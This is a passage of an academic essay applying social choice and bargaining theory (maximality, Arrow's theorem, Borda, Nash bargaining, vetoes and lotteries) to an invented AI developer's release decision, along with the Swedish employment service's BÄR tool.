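The repair works, but it requires the parties to pick a value of w, which is what they could not agree on. It also excludes cost as a tie-breaker, though a developer may reasonably care about it. A simpler remedy is to include cost from the start, as a third column. Restricted release would no longer dominate Old filters, because Old filters is cheaper. The developer would have a longer list to choose from, but would not have discarded an option without considering its main advantage.

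The problem extends beyond cost. In the same book chapter, Herlitz treats both Chang's idea of committing to an option and Norman Daniels's proposal that health authorities deliberate when their principles run out as second steps. A vote on the surviving options is also a second step, so its result could depend on which options were on the original list.

### A series of permitted switches

A developer can also go wrong by choosing a maximal option every time. Suppose it starts with Restricted release. In January a manager who sets w at 1 scores Full release at 60 and Restricted release at 57, so she switches to Full release, and the team dismantles the new filters. In June a more cautious successor, who sets w at 2, wants filters again, but the team can only bring back the old ones. He scores Old filters at 46 and Full release at 40, so he switches to Old filters.

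Both managers used an admissible rate and made a permissible choice. Yet the developer has gone from 65% of tasks and 8 failures to 64% and 9, which is worse whichever rate is used. The loss occurred only because Restricted release was no longer available in June, when the successor would otherwise have chosen it. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, among others, has written about such sequences.

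The developer could also lose money. If the team can rebuild the new filters for a fee, the successor has a good reason to pay it. A third manager might then switch to Full release and restart the cycle. Decision theorists call this a money pump. This one is weak because maximality permits each switch but doesn't require it.

One proposed fix is resolute choice, which means making a plan and keeping to it. If the developer had planned to stay with Restricted release for a year, neither switch would have happened. But the second manager may see no reason to follow a plan he didn't make.

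Another approach is to look ahead and work backwards from the later choices. The first manager could have foreseen that a successor might want filters and kept the new ones in storage. This is sensible advice, but she still couldn't know exactly what to expect, because when w is between 1 and 2 her successor could permissibly keep Full release or switch to Old filters.

Herlitz prefers to use one admissible rate for every decision. This prevents the loss because Restricted release scores higher than Old filters at every rate, but somebody again has to choose the rate.

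A developer could instead record the options it has given up and refuse to switch to any option that one of them dominates. This rule needs no exchange rate, and it would have stopped the switch in June. But a decision someone else made in January would then leave the successor stuck with Full release, which he considers worse than Old filters.

### The Swedish employment service

*Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance* (de Fine Licht, 2025) builds these tests into a three-phase process for public agencies. An agency first defines the values at stake and checks whether they really conflict. It then uses dominance, supervaluation and maximality to discard inferior systems, and looks for technical improvements that would reduce the conflict. Finally, it uses a fair procedure to address any conflict that remains.

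His example is BÄR, a tool the Swedish Public Employment Service uses to decide how much support jobseekers get. A neural network trained on past cases estimates each person's chance of finding work. It then sorts people into those who need little help, those who suit a programme called Prepare and Match, and those who need more intensive support. Caseworkers formally make the decision, but the service tells them to follow the tool in most cases.

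The network was right 68% of the time, and a simpler linear model was right 66% of the time. De Fine Licht finds that neither dominates the other, because the network is more accurate and the linear model is easier to explain. Both beat random guessing, which scored 57%. He also reports 10% for caseworkers predicting long-term unemployment, but that is so far below chance that it probably doesn't measure the same thing as the other figures.

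Supervaluation doesn't rank one model above the other either, because the network is better on every reading of "accuracy" and the linear model is better on every reading of "legal justification". Legal justification matters here because Swedish agencies have to give reasons for their decisions.

De Fine Licht then applies maximality and tentatively favours the linear model, because he judges that two points of accuracy do not make up for the network's weaknesses on legality and democracy. This goes further than Sen's test allows, because it assumes an exchange rate between accuracy and the other values that people who put more weight on accuracy could reject. De Fine Licht also points out that the service makes hundreds of thousands of these decisions, so two points could affect many people.

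The stronger case against the network comes from the technical phase, when the service also tried a decision tree combined with six linear models. People could follow how this model reached its decisions, and it was right 74% of the time. The service had tried to explain the network's decisions with a program called LIME, but LIME could give different explanations for the same prediction. The tree-based model therefore dominates the network on accuracy and ease of explanation.

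Even so, de Fine Licht does not rule out the network. He says that neural networks have the potential to do better, that the government has told agencies to adopt AI, and that simple models may not count as AI. If following that instruction is a value in its own right, the network is better on one dimension and so is not dominated. Elimination therefore seems less neutral than it first appears, because anyone who can add a dimension can protect their favourite by choosing one on which it does well. An agency would do better to settle the list of dimensions before it sees the results.

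The tests could not resolve some of the conflicts. People disagree about what makes predictions fair to different groups, and when the groups find work at different rates, no useful model can satisfy all the main definitions of fairness. The service has to choose among them. It also has to decide how much speed to give up so that caseworkers can properly justify their decisions.

De Fine Licht leaves these questions to a fair procedure because he thinks choosing at random among the remaining options would not address the disagreement or give affected people a reason they could accept. Here he follows Herlitz and Sadek (2021), who argue in *Social Choice, Nondeterminacy, and Public Reasoning* that society has to deliberate in public when its criteria do not settle a choice. He also appeals to John Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice, on which a fair procedure makes its outcome just, much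 as a fair bet makes the winnings fair.

Rawls's idea applies only where no independent standard identifies the right outcome. A committee that chose an unlawful tool would be wrong however fairly it had deliberated. This is a good reason to discard inferior options first and use the procedure only for what the other standards do not settle.

For the employment service, de Fine Licht proposes a committee of jobseekers, caseworkers, lawyers, unions, employers and technical experts. They would deliberate and then vote or otherwise combine their preferences, with published reasons and a right of appeal. The service had none of this when it first deployed BÄR, so the case doesn't yet show how well such a committee would work.

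## Voting among stakeholders

After the developer in the invented case discards Weak restriction, the stakeholders still disagree about Full release, Restricted release and Delay. A vote could settle this without anyone naming an exchange rate, because each voter only has to rank the options. Two people can both rank Restricted release above Delay even if one uses w = 2 and the other denies that safety and capability have a common measure. Someone who thinks no amount of useful work makes up for a severe failure can also vote, ranking Delay first.

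Some people cannot even rank the options. Standard voting theory assumes that each voter can rank any two options or call them a tie, but Wang's imagined ethics experts, who agree that no single set of weights is correct, could not honestly fill in such a ballot.

### Majority rule with two options

The case for majority rule is strong when there are only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Christian List sets out in *Social Choice Theory*. The rule must handle every combination of votes, treat all voters alike and treat both options alike. Gaining votes must also never hurt an option and must always break a tie in its favour.

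A developer might have a reason to choose a voting rule that favours one option. If a model is released only when two thirds of the voters agree, for example, the rule favours delay by making it the default. List thinks such a rule can be justified where there is a presumption in favour of one side, like the presumption of innocence in a jury trial. Whether there should be a similar presumption in favour of delay is a moral question that people have to answer before they vote.

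Majorities can also be good at finding facts. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each voter is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. A panel of engineers could use this to judge whether a filter works. But if all 101 rely on the same faulty test report, their majority is little more reliable than a single vote. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. In the invented case, a vote could find the truth only if w has a correct value and the voters are better than chance at recognising what follows from it.

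### A cycle among three options

Suppose three stakeholders have one vote each. The critic in this table thinks partial safeguards give customers false comfort, and would rather they had an openly unprotected model than a half-protected one.

| Stakeholder | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Full release | Restricted release | Delay |
| Safety team | Restricted release | Delay | Full release |
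| Critic | Delay | Full release | Restricted release |

The users and the critic prefer Full release to Restricted release. The users and the safety team prefer Restricted release to Delay. The safety team and the critic prefer Delay to Full release. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, although each stakeholder's ranking is consistent. Condorcet discovered this problem too.

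Committees often vote on two options and then put the winner against the third. Here the order of the votes decides everything:

| First vote | Winner | Final vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release or Restricted release | Full release | Full release or Delay | Delay |
| Restricted release or Delay | Restricted release | Restricted release or Full release | Full release |
| Delay or Full release | Delay | Delay or Restricted release | Restricted release |

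Whoever sets the agenda can pick the winner by keeping that option for the final vote, but voters might anticipate this. With the agenda in the top row, the users can foresee that Full release will lose to Delay, their last choice. If they vote for Restricted release at the start, it wins the first vote and then beats Delay. Even if all three stakeholders look ahead, the chair can still get any result by choosing a different order, since the agendas in the table then produce Restricted release, Delay and Full release respectively.

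It is hard to say how often this would happen. If all rankings were equally likely, three voters with three options would produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6% of the time. The share rises with more voters and options. List notes that even small systematic departures from equal likelihood can make cycles much rarer. A cycle doesn't require many critics. With 49 users, 49 members of the safety team and 2 critics, the cycle remains, because any two of these groups have a majority.

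### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps a cleverer rule would avoid the cycle. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that every rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking has to give up something. He asked for five things:

- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of rankings, including combinations that contain the critic's.
- **Ordering.** The group's ranking is complete and consistent. If the group puts Full release above Restricted release and Restricted release above Delay, it also puts Full release above Delay.
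- **Weak Pareto principle.** If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's order of Full release and Restricted release depends only on how the voters order those two, wherever they put Delay.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no voter whose preferences the group always follows, whatever everyone else wants.

With at least two voters and at least three options, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting on each pair meets every condition except ordering, which fails when the majority preferences form a cycle. Any rule that meets the other four conditions will fail to produce an ordering for some combinations of rankings, though not necessarily for all of them. People who choose a voting rule are therefore also choosing which kind of failure to risk.

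The most familiar rule, in which everyone names a favourite and the most popular option wins, does not satisfy independence. Suppose 34 stakeholders rank Full release first, Restricted release second and Delay third. Another 33 prefer Restricted release, then Delay, then Full release, and the last 33 prefer Delay, then Restricted release, then Full release. Full release wins with 34 votes, although the other 66 voters prefer both other options. Without Delay on the ballot, Restricted release would win by 66 to 34.

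The group could instead give up on a complete ranking and prefer one option to another only when everybody does. This never produces a cycle, but it would leave the three stakeholders' dispute unresolved.

### Comparing how strongly people care

Arrow's rankings don't measure strength of preference. The users might barely mind having Restricted release instead of Full release, while the critic might be appalled by it. Arrow excluded such comparisons because he thought comparing one person's utility with another's "has no meaning". Amartya Sen showed how much the theorem depends on excluding them.

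Suppose each stakeholder scores the options from 0 to 10:

| Stakeholder | Full release | Restricted release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Safety team | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Critic | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 19 | 18 |

Restricted release wins, but a 10 from the critic might stand for twice as much as a 10 from the users. If we double the critic's scores, the totals become 14, 19 and 28, and Delay wins. We can't tell from the ballots which totals are right. Sen proved that Arrow's result still holds when people give numerical scores, if each person uses a private scale. We can avoid the impossibility only if we can compare the scales in some way.

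People who turned to voting because they had no exchange rate between safety and capability would now need an exchange rate between one person's satisfaction and another's. (The Nash solution, a rule from bargaining theory, avoids this by multiplying the parties' gains instead of adding their scores.)

Some rules require less comparison between people than others. A version of John Rawls's principle favours whichever option leaves the worst-off person best placed, so we need to know who is worse off than whom, but not by how much. We could also count the people each option leaves worse off than they are today, which needs only a shared idea of "worse off than today". List finds such head counts less compelling than the other rules. With AI, one weakness is that a head count would treat a biologist whose harmless question was blocked the same as a customer whose records the model wiped.

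Arrow's restriction is also easier to defend for voting than for a planner trying to judge everyone's welfare, because stakeholders who know that strong feelings earn extra weight have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

### When the options lie on one line

In 1948, the economist Duncan Black found the best-known way of avoiding cycles. The three options form a line from permissive to cautious, with Full release at one end, Restricted release in the middle and Delay at the other. A voter's preferences are single-peaked if the voter has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. The users and the safety team have single-peaked preferences, but the critic doesn't, because the critic prefers both ends to the middle.

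Now suppose the critic stops worrying about false comfort and ranks Delay first, Restricted release second and Full release third. Restricted release beats Full release with the votes of the safety team and the critic, and it beats Delay with the votes of the users and the safety team. Black proved that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle of the line, always beats or ties with every other option.

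The exchange rate w helps explain the source of the cycle. The users' ranking fits w = 1, and the safety team's fits w = 2. The critic's original ranking fits no value of w, because ranking Delay above Full release requires w to be above about 1.67, and ranking Full release above Restricted release requires it to be below 1.25. The critic was using a consideration that appears in neither column of the table.

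Majority voting can't produce a cycle when voters disagree only about w, however many options there are. As w rises, the order of any two options changes at most once. So with an odd number of voters, the voter with the median w is on the winning side of every paired vote, and the majority's ranking is the same as that voter's. With voters at 1, 2 and 3, the group ranks the options as the voter at w = 2 does, and Restricted release wins. Majority voting is safest among people who accept a common measure and disagree about the rate, though many who deny that one exists may also happen to have preferences that match some value of w.

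If preferences over three options are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last. So if each option is somebody's last choice, as in the original example, no arrangement of the options along a line makes everyone's preferences single-peaked. A cycle is then possible, though not certain.

I expect many real disputes about AI to fail the test, because they are about more than how cautious to be. Suppose the developer could also give the full model only to a few vetted companies. Someone worried about accidents might place this option between Restricted release and Delay, while someone worried about a few companies gaining too much power might put it below both Full release and Delay. Filters raise the same problem, since a biologist and a security researcher may want the same overall strictness but disagree about which subjects to block.

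Discussion may lead people to see the options as points on a single scale. Whoever draws up the ballot could also impose such a scale by offering only options that differ in caution. That would make a cycle less likely, but people who share the critic's worry about false comfort might find no option that addresses it.

### Criteria as voters

Arrow's theorem still applies if a developer lets one manager decide, because the manager has several criteria and each criterion gives a ranking of the options, much like a voter's. Arrow and Hervé Raynaud applied the theorem to industrial decisions of this kind in 1986.

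Suppose the manager ranks the options by three criteria. On useful work, the order is Full release, Restricted release, Delay. On resistance to deliberate misuse, it might be Restricted release, Delay, Full release, if the new filters stop requests that the older model would answer. On how well customers understand their risk, it might be Delay, Full release, Restricted release, for the critic's reason. These rankings are the same as the three stakeholders', so a manager who decides alone by following the majority of the criteria will end up in the same cycle.

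Arrow's conditions also apply when criteria take the place of voters. The weak Pareto principle becomes the rule that one option is better than another if it is better on every criterion. Non-dictatorship rules out a criterion that always prevails over the others. Someone who believes safety always takes priority over capability rejects this condition, so the theorem does not apply to their view.

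Choosing by a majority of criteria can go wrong even without a cycle. If tasks completed and failures are the only criteria, they rank the undominated options in opposite orders. Any third criterion then decides every pair of those options, because the first two cancel out. A developer that added cost and followed the majority would be choosing among them on cost alone while appearing to balance three criteria.

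Philosophers have debated criteria mostly in connection with science. As Boyer Kassem (2026) recounts in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, Thomas Kuhn held that scientists can weigh a theory's virtues differently and so make different but equally rational choices. Samir Okasha argued that Arrow's conditions are reasonable requirements for choosing between theories, which suggests that no acceptable rule exists. He found this puzzling, since scientists do seem to judge rationally which theory is best. He answered that, in at least some cases, scientists can use Sen's solution of drawing on richer information than rankings.

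For the manager, that richer information would be the exchange rate at which extra resistance to misuse makes up for lost work. This partly supports the practical critic who wants developers to state their exchange rate. A manager who wants a complete ranking of the options but refuses to state any exchange rate has to abandon another of Arrow's conditions.

Morreau (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, replies that Okasha's argument doesn't apply to some important scientific choices, because the criteria can't rank the rival theories in every possible order. Universal domain is then too strong a requirement. It is also too strong for a single release. Once the test results are in, the failure column can't rank Full release above Delay, so the manager's rule doesn't have to handle that ranking. But a developer that wants one rule for all its future models can't know how they will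 score, so universal domain is much harder to dismiss for a standing policy.

### Moral theories as voters

A member of the developer's board might be torn between moral theories whose stakes nobody can compare. Some theories only rank acts, without measuring how much worse one is than another. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes little sense to ask whether the gap between murder and lying is larger than the gap between lying and failing to help. For such cases, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) treating each theory as a voter, with a weight equal to the person's credence in it (how likely she thinks it is to be true).

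*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) rejects the simplest approach, which is to follow the most likely moral theory. In its example, a judge is very confident that a defendant is innocent and knows that a crowd will riot if she acquits him. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks conviction first, a retrial second and acquittal third. She has 34% credence in one that ranks a retrial first, acquittal second and conviction third, and 31% in one that ranks acquittal first, a retrial second and conviction third. If she followed the most likely theory, she would convict. But a retrial seems the better choice, because every theory ranks it first or second.

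The Borda rule gives this result. Under each theory, an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The rule multiplies each score by the credence in that theory and adds up the results. With credences in percentages, the totals are 68 for the retrial, −8 for acquittal and −60 for conviction.

MacAskill and colleagues prefer Borda to rules that always choose an option that beats every other in paired votes. Under those rules, raising one's credence in a theory can lead to a result that is worse according to that theory, which never happens under Borda. In their example, a military commander becomes more confident in a theory that ranks plan D above plan B, and the result under one of these rules changes from D to B.

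Borda also has problems, which appear if the board member's theories rank the options as the users, the safety team and the critic did. The top of each column lists her credences in those rankings, in that order. In the last column, the developer has added a longer delay, which every theory ranks immediately below the original Delay.

| Option | 40%, 30%, 30% | 40%, 35%, 25% | 40%, 30%, 30%, longer delay added |
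|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Restricted release | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Delay | −20 | −30 | 80 |
| Longer delay | not offered | not offered | −120 |

MacAskill and colleagues discuss a hiring decision with a cycle like this one and conclude that the ranking with the highest credence should win. Borda gives the same result when the credences are 40%, 30% and 30%, selecting Full release. At 40%, 35% and 25%, it selects Restricted release, although the ranking with Full release on top still has the highest credence. This is defensible, since the board member has 35% credence in a theory that ranks Full release last and only 25% in one that ranks Restricted release last. But it means that Borda doesn't always give the result that MacAskill and colleagues' reasoning about the hiring decision would require.

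The last column shows a more worrying effect, in which adding a longer delay that nobody wants moves the original Delay from last place to first. This happens because Delay now earns points under every theory for ranking above the longer one. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, calls the Borda rule "highly and implausibly sensitive" to inferior options and near-copies. As with the cost tie-breaker, anyone who can add options could exploit this.

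Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, raises a related objection about how to count options. MacAskill proposed using a measure on the set of options instead of a simple count, but Tarsney doubts that any natural measure would keep irrelevant details of the situation from affecting the result. He also objects that Borda implicitly treats rankings as quantities. Each step down the list lowers an option's score by the same number of points, which assumes the kind of information about sizes that a theory like Kant's is supposed to lack.

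Tarsney prefers the uncovered set rule. Roughly, it discards an option only if some other option beats both that option and everything that option beats. In the board member's case, this removes the longer delay, so nobody gains by adding a decoy, but she is left with the same three options she was struggling to choose between.

The theories may not even provide the same kind of information. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney notes that some provide quantities, some only rankings, and some perhaps just a division into permissible and impermissible options. He considers adding structure to the simpler theories, removing it from the richer ones, or combining theories in several stages, and tentatively defends the staged approach as the least bad. Stakeholders differ in the same way. If they vote by ranking the options, an economist with a precise exchange rate can't express it, and someone who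 only considers Full release forbidden may not have a full ranking to give.

### Votes that misstate preferences

Stakeholders, unlike moral theories, can misreport their rankings. Suppose 100 stakeholders use the Borda rule, with 40 holding the users' ranking, 35 the safety team's and 25 the critic's. Restricted release wins with 20 points, and Full release has 10. If ten users pretend to prefer Delay to Restricted release, Restricted release drops to 0, Delay rises to −10, and Full release wins with 10. If all forty users do the same, Restricted release falls to −60 and Delay, the users' least preferred option, wins with 50.

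Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a voter can sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking under any voting rule that accepts every combination of rankings, always names a single winner, allows at least three options to win and has no dictator.

In practice, voters often know too little about one another to exploit this, and under some rules working out how to cheat can be computationally very hard. These defences seem weaker for disputes about AI releases if only a few stakeholders vote and they have argued about their positions for weeks. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees also argue that some strategic voting is harmless, such as voting for an acceptable compromise to keep out something worse. The users who backed Restricted release early to stop Delay did this. The ten who pretended to like Delay did something more troubling, because they supported an option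 they wanted to lose.

Voting rules can protect better against exaggeration when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose the stakeholders agree that each will name a value of w and that they will use the median. With answers of 1, 2 and 3, the median is 2 and Restricted release wins. If the most cautious person says 6 instead of 3, the median is still 2. With an average, the same exaggeration would move the result from 2 to 3 and select Delay. Using the median therefore removes the reward for exaggeration that arises when people negotiate an admissible range. But this only works for people willing to express their view as a value of w, and the critic's original ranking can't be expressed that way.

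### Who gets a vote, and how much it counts

Every voting rule starts from a fixed list of voters, so the rule can't determine who belongs on the list. But the list can decide the outcome. With voters at 1, 2 and 3, the median is 2. Adding two more customers at 1 lowers it to 1, so Full release wins, while adding two strangers at 3 raises it to 3, so Delay wins. The stakeholders could vote on whom to include, but they would first need a list of who can vote on that.

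One vote each is also hard to defend when the stakes are very unequal. List describes a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that, to maximize total benefit in a choice between two options, each person's vote should be proportional to what that person stands to gain or lose. Suppose 100 customers would each gain 1 unit from Full release over Restricted release, and one stranger would lose 150 units in a break-in. Full release wins 100 to 1 with equal votes but loses 150 to 100 with weighted votes. But setting the weights requires comparing the stranger's loss with the customers' gains, which voting seemed to make unnecessary.

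AI adds a further difficulty because nobody knows beforehand who the stranger will be. Some of the extra failures under Full release will harm people who have never heard of the developer. An advocate could vote on their behalf, but someone would have to appoint the advocate and decide how many votes they get. If the developer does both, it can give the advocate too few votes to affect the result.

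Requiring a two-thirds vote for release gives absent people some protection by making release harder, and nobody has to identify them. It works only if enough voters share the absent people's concern. If every voter is a customer with w = 1, Full release will win unanimously under any threshold.

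## Bargaining, vetoes and lotteries

Under majority rule, 51 stakeholders can impose Full release on the other 49. When people bargain, every party must accept the deal, so a minority can hold out for better terms. The parties can also add terms that no ballot would list, such as extra staff for the safety team in return for an earlier release.

Suppose the developer's product side and its safety side have to agree on one of the three remaining options. If they can't agree, the board shuts the product down, including the older model. This outcome is the disagreement point, and both sides value it at 0. Each side puts a number on what it would gain from each option compared with the disagreement point. These numbers are invented, like the other figures in the case.

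| Option | Product side's gain | Safety side's gain | Gains multiplied | Gains added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Restricted release | 6 | 4 | 24 | 10 |
| Delay | 2 | 8 | 16 | 10 |

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) argued that the solution is the agreement with the largest product of gains. Here that is Restricted release, with a product of 24.

Multiplying the two sides' gains doesn't require anyone to judge whether the safety side's 8 is a bigger gain than the product side's 6. If all the safety side's numbers were ten times larger, the products would be 100 for Full release, 240 for Restricted release and 160 for Delay, so Restricted release would still win. If the gains were added instead, the totals would be 20, 46 and 82, and the winner would change from Full release to Delay.

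Each side does need a scale of its own, though, and it can get one by comparing gambles. The product side's 6 means it finds Restricted release as good as a 60% chance of Full release and a 40% chance of shutdown. The safety side's 4 means it finds Restricted release as good as a 50% chance of Delay and a 50% chance of shutdown. Neither side needs to know how the other feels to make these comparisons, but people who cannot rank the options at all could not supply the numbers.

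Parties who can only rank the options have fewer rules to choose from. Kıbrıs and Sertel (2007), in *Bargaining over a finite set of alternatives*, found only two that satisfy a basic set of properties. Under one of them, unanimity compromise, both sides work down their rankings until they have both reached the same option. This selects Restricted release, everyone's second choice. As with the Borda rule, adding options can change the result. If the developer added two longer delays that everyone ranked just below Delay, the rule would select Delay instead.

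### Why multiply?

Multiplying looks arbitrary, but Nash derived it from four conditions, or axioms. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives them these names:

- **Pareto optimality.** No other available agreement is better for one party and at least as good for the rest.
- **Symmetry.** If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
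- **Scale invariance.** The agreement stays the same when a party changes the units or the zero point of its own scale.
- **Contraction independence.** If the parties would settle on an agreement, they still settle on it after other agreements become unavailable.

Nash proved that only his rule satisfies all four. For two parties the proof is short:

1. Find the agreement with the largest product and rescale each party's numbers so that both gain 1 from it. Scale invariance allows this.
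2. No available agreement now gives the parties a combined gain above 2. If one did, they could mix in a small chance of it and get a product above 1.
3. Imagine a larger, symmetrical set of agreements that contains all the real ones and has no combined gain above 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality select the agreement where each party gains 1.
4. That agreement is also in the real set, so contraction independence selects it there too.

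The second step assumes that the parties can agree to a lottery, which changes the result in the invented case. A coin toss between Full release and Delay is worth 6 on average to the product side and 4.5 to the safety side. Restricted release is worth 6 and 4, so the toss is better for the safety side and equally good for the product side. Multiplying the two sides' values gives the highest result, about 27, for a lottery with a 45% chance of Full release and a 55% chance of Delay. Nash's rule therefore selects Restricted release only if the parties have to pick one of the three options outright. *Nash bargaining theory when the number of alternatives can be finite* (Mariotti, 1998) gives axioms that lead to Nash's rule for short lists of this kind.

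Contraction independence is the most disputed of the four axioms. If a regulator bans Full release, Nash's rule still selects Restricted release. But one could argue that Restricted release was a compromise between Full release and Delay, and that the compromise should move towards Delay once Full release is banned. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) recounts a general version of this objection by the economist William Thomson, who asked why the compromise shouldn't move against a party if the lost options all favoured that party.

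Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the axiom of contraction independence with a requirement that new options never hurt a party, provided the most the others could hope for stays the same. Nash's rule can violate this requirement. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) gives an example in which Nash's rule gives two players 0.7 each, but gives them 0.8 and 0.65 when the set of possible agreements grows.

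The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same share of the most it could gain. Equal shares may be impossible with a short list of options, so the natural adaptation is to choose the option that makes the smaller share as large as possible. Full release gives the safety side 12.5% of its maximum, and Delay gives the product side 20%. Restricted release gives the two sides 60% and 50%, so it is chosen again.

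Another rule adds these shares. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) derives it from axioms that include a weak form of contraction independence, which the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions also satisfy. The totals are 1.125 for Full release, 1.1 for Restricted release and 1.2 for Delay, so this rule selects Delay. None of the three rules needs a common measure between the parties, but they do not all select the same option.

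### The power to walk away

Suppose the product side can release the model without the safety side's consent. Resignations and bad press would make this worse for the product side than an agreed Full release, so it values a breakdown at 5. The safety side still values one at 0. Relative to this new disagreement point, the product side gains 5 from Full release and 1 from Restricted release, and it would refuse Delay. The safety side gains 1 from Full release and 4 from Restricted release. Nash's rule multiplies the two sides' gains, which gives 5 × 1 = 5 for Full release and 1 × 4 = 4 for Restricted release, so it selects Full release. If the parties can use lotteries, the chance of Full release rises from 45% to 76%.

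Nobody's opinion of the three options has changed. The product side gets more because it would lose less if negotiations broke down. A rival about to launch a similar model could strengthen the product side's bargaining position in the same way.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the rule is for. Kıbrıs distinguishes between a bargaining rule as a description of how negotiations end and as advice, like an arbitrator's. Nash's rule is plausible here as a description, since people who can go ahead without an agreement often get their way. It is much harder to defend as advice, because the ability to act without someone's consent is no reason for that person to accept less.

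Even as a description, it may overstate the threat. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argue that the chance to leave affects the deal only if a bargainer would really take it, and their experiment supported this prediction over the conventional one. Restricted release is worth 6 to the product side and releasing alone is worth 5, so the product side would do worse by carrying out its threat. A safety side that sees this can hold out for Restricted release. If releasing alone were worth 7, the threat would be credible. The 5 would also count in full if the product side received it throughout the dispute, for example from a trial release already under way.

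Fear of a breakdown weakens a party's bargaining position too. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union negotiates with a candidate country over a tariff that the country wants to keep high. If both sides are risk-neutral, Nash's rule sets the tariff at 50%. If the country is risk-averse in the way Kıbrıs assumes, the tariff falls to 33% under Nash's rule and 38% under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. A safety team that fears a shutdown would get a worse deal in the same way, even though its fear has nothing to do with how safe the model is.

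Parties can therefore gain by hiding their fear. If the safety side claims Restricted release is worth only 2 to it, the products become 10, 12 and 16, and Delay wins. Nash avoided this problem by assuming that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences. His assumption might be roughly true of two teams who have worked together for years, but it is unlikely to hold between a company and a regulator.

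Nash also limited his theory to cases where neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. The stranger whose computer the model might break into has not consented and takes no part in the bargaining, so the product side and the safety side could reach a deal that satisfies all four axioms and leaves that stranger worse off.

### Vetoes and defaults

A right of veto is only as valuable as what happens after someone uses it. As Kıbrıs points out, an agreement needs everybody, but any single party can bring about the disagreement point by refusing. Suppose that both sides have a veto and keep the values they had at the start. The default, meaning what happens when nobody agrees on anything, then settles most of the matter:

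| Default | Worth to product side | Worth to safety side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers keep the older model | 2 | 8 | Delay |
| The new model goes out unfiltered | 10 | 1 | Full release |
| The board shuts the product down | 0 | 0 | Open to bargaining |

The safety side gets its favourite by refusing everything else if the default is the older model, and the product side can do the same if the default is release. The sides have something to bargain about only in the last row, where each would prefer any of the three options to the default. A board that wants a compromise could choose a default that both sides dislike. But both sides would have to believe that the board would enforce it, and customers would lose both models if talks failed.

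A two-thirds rule favours the default less strongly than a veto, since blocking a release takes 34 objectors in 100 rather than one. If withdrawing a model also requires two-thirds, the rule protects those who favour release once the model is out. A restricted release would then stay in place even if 60 of the 100 wanted to go back to the older model.

The best argument for making "no release" the default is that a delay is usually easier to undo than a release. A developer can end a delay next month, but once people have downloaded a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), nobody can reliably get every copy back. However, this default gives the safety side no reason to negotiate, and customers have to wait for the new model. A time limit could help. For example, the older model could stay in place for 90 days, followed by full release unless the parties had agreed on something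 else. The safety side would then have a reason to accept filters early, but it would also have a reason to resist the time limit, because full release would become the default after 90 days.

### Choosing by lot

Once elimination has left only Full release and Restricted release, the developer could toss a coin. If Raz is right that reason permits either option, the toss can't select the wrong one. A coin toss is also quick, and nobody can influence it by controlling the agenda or exaggerating. Nash accepted that a fair bargain might use chance to decide which party gains.

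A coin toss looks worse when a right answer exists but nobody knows it, as in a medical diagnosis, because it doesn't use any evidence the parties have.

Random dictatorship extends the coin toss to many stakeholders. Someone draws one ballot at random, and the first choice on that ballot wins. If 40 of 100 stakeholders favour Full release, 35 Restricted release and 25 Delay, the options have a 40%, 35% and 25% chance of winning. Nobody has a reason to vote strategically, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then naming anything but the voter's real favourite can only make the result worse for them. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't rule out such a method, because it covers rules in which the ballots alone determine the winner.

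Random dictatorship can select an extreme option. If one stakeholder in a hundred favours the absurd option with 5,000 failures, it has a 1% chance of winning, so the developer needs to eliminate such options before the draw. It also ignores compromises. Suppose each of two people values their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. Drawing a ballot gives each person 0.5 on average, while the compromise would give each 0.7.

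De Fine Licht objected that choosing at random gives the people affected no reason they could accept. The organisers can at least explain that they drew lots because the sides had equally good claims, and that each side got an equal chance. That is a reason to accept the method, but it doesn't explain why the benefits to other customers were worth the risk to someone whose records the model wiped. If she had no ballot, she didn't get an equal chance either.

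A lottery also has to bind the loser. The safety side may welcome a coin toss between Full release and Delay, since it is worth 4.5 to them on average. But if the coin lands on Full release, the safety side gets only 1 and has a reason to ask for Restricted release instead. Over many releases, wins and losses would tend to even out, but a single severe accident might matter more than all the tosses the safety side had won.

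### Bargaining between moral theories

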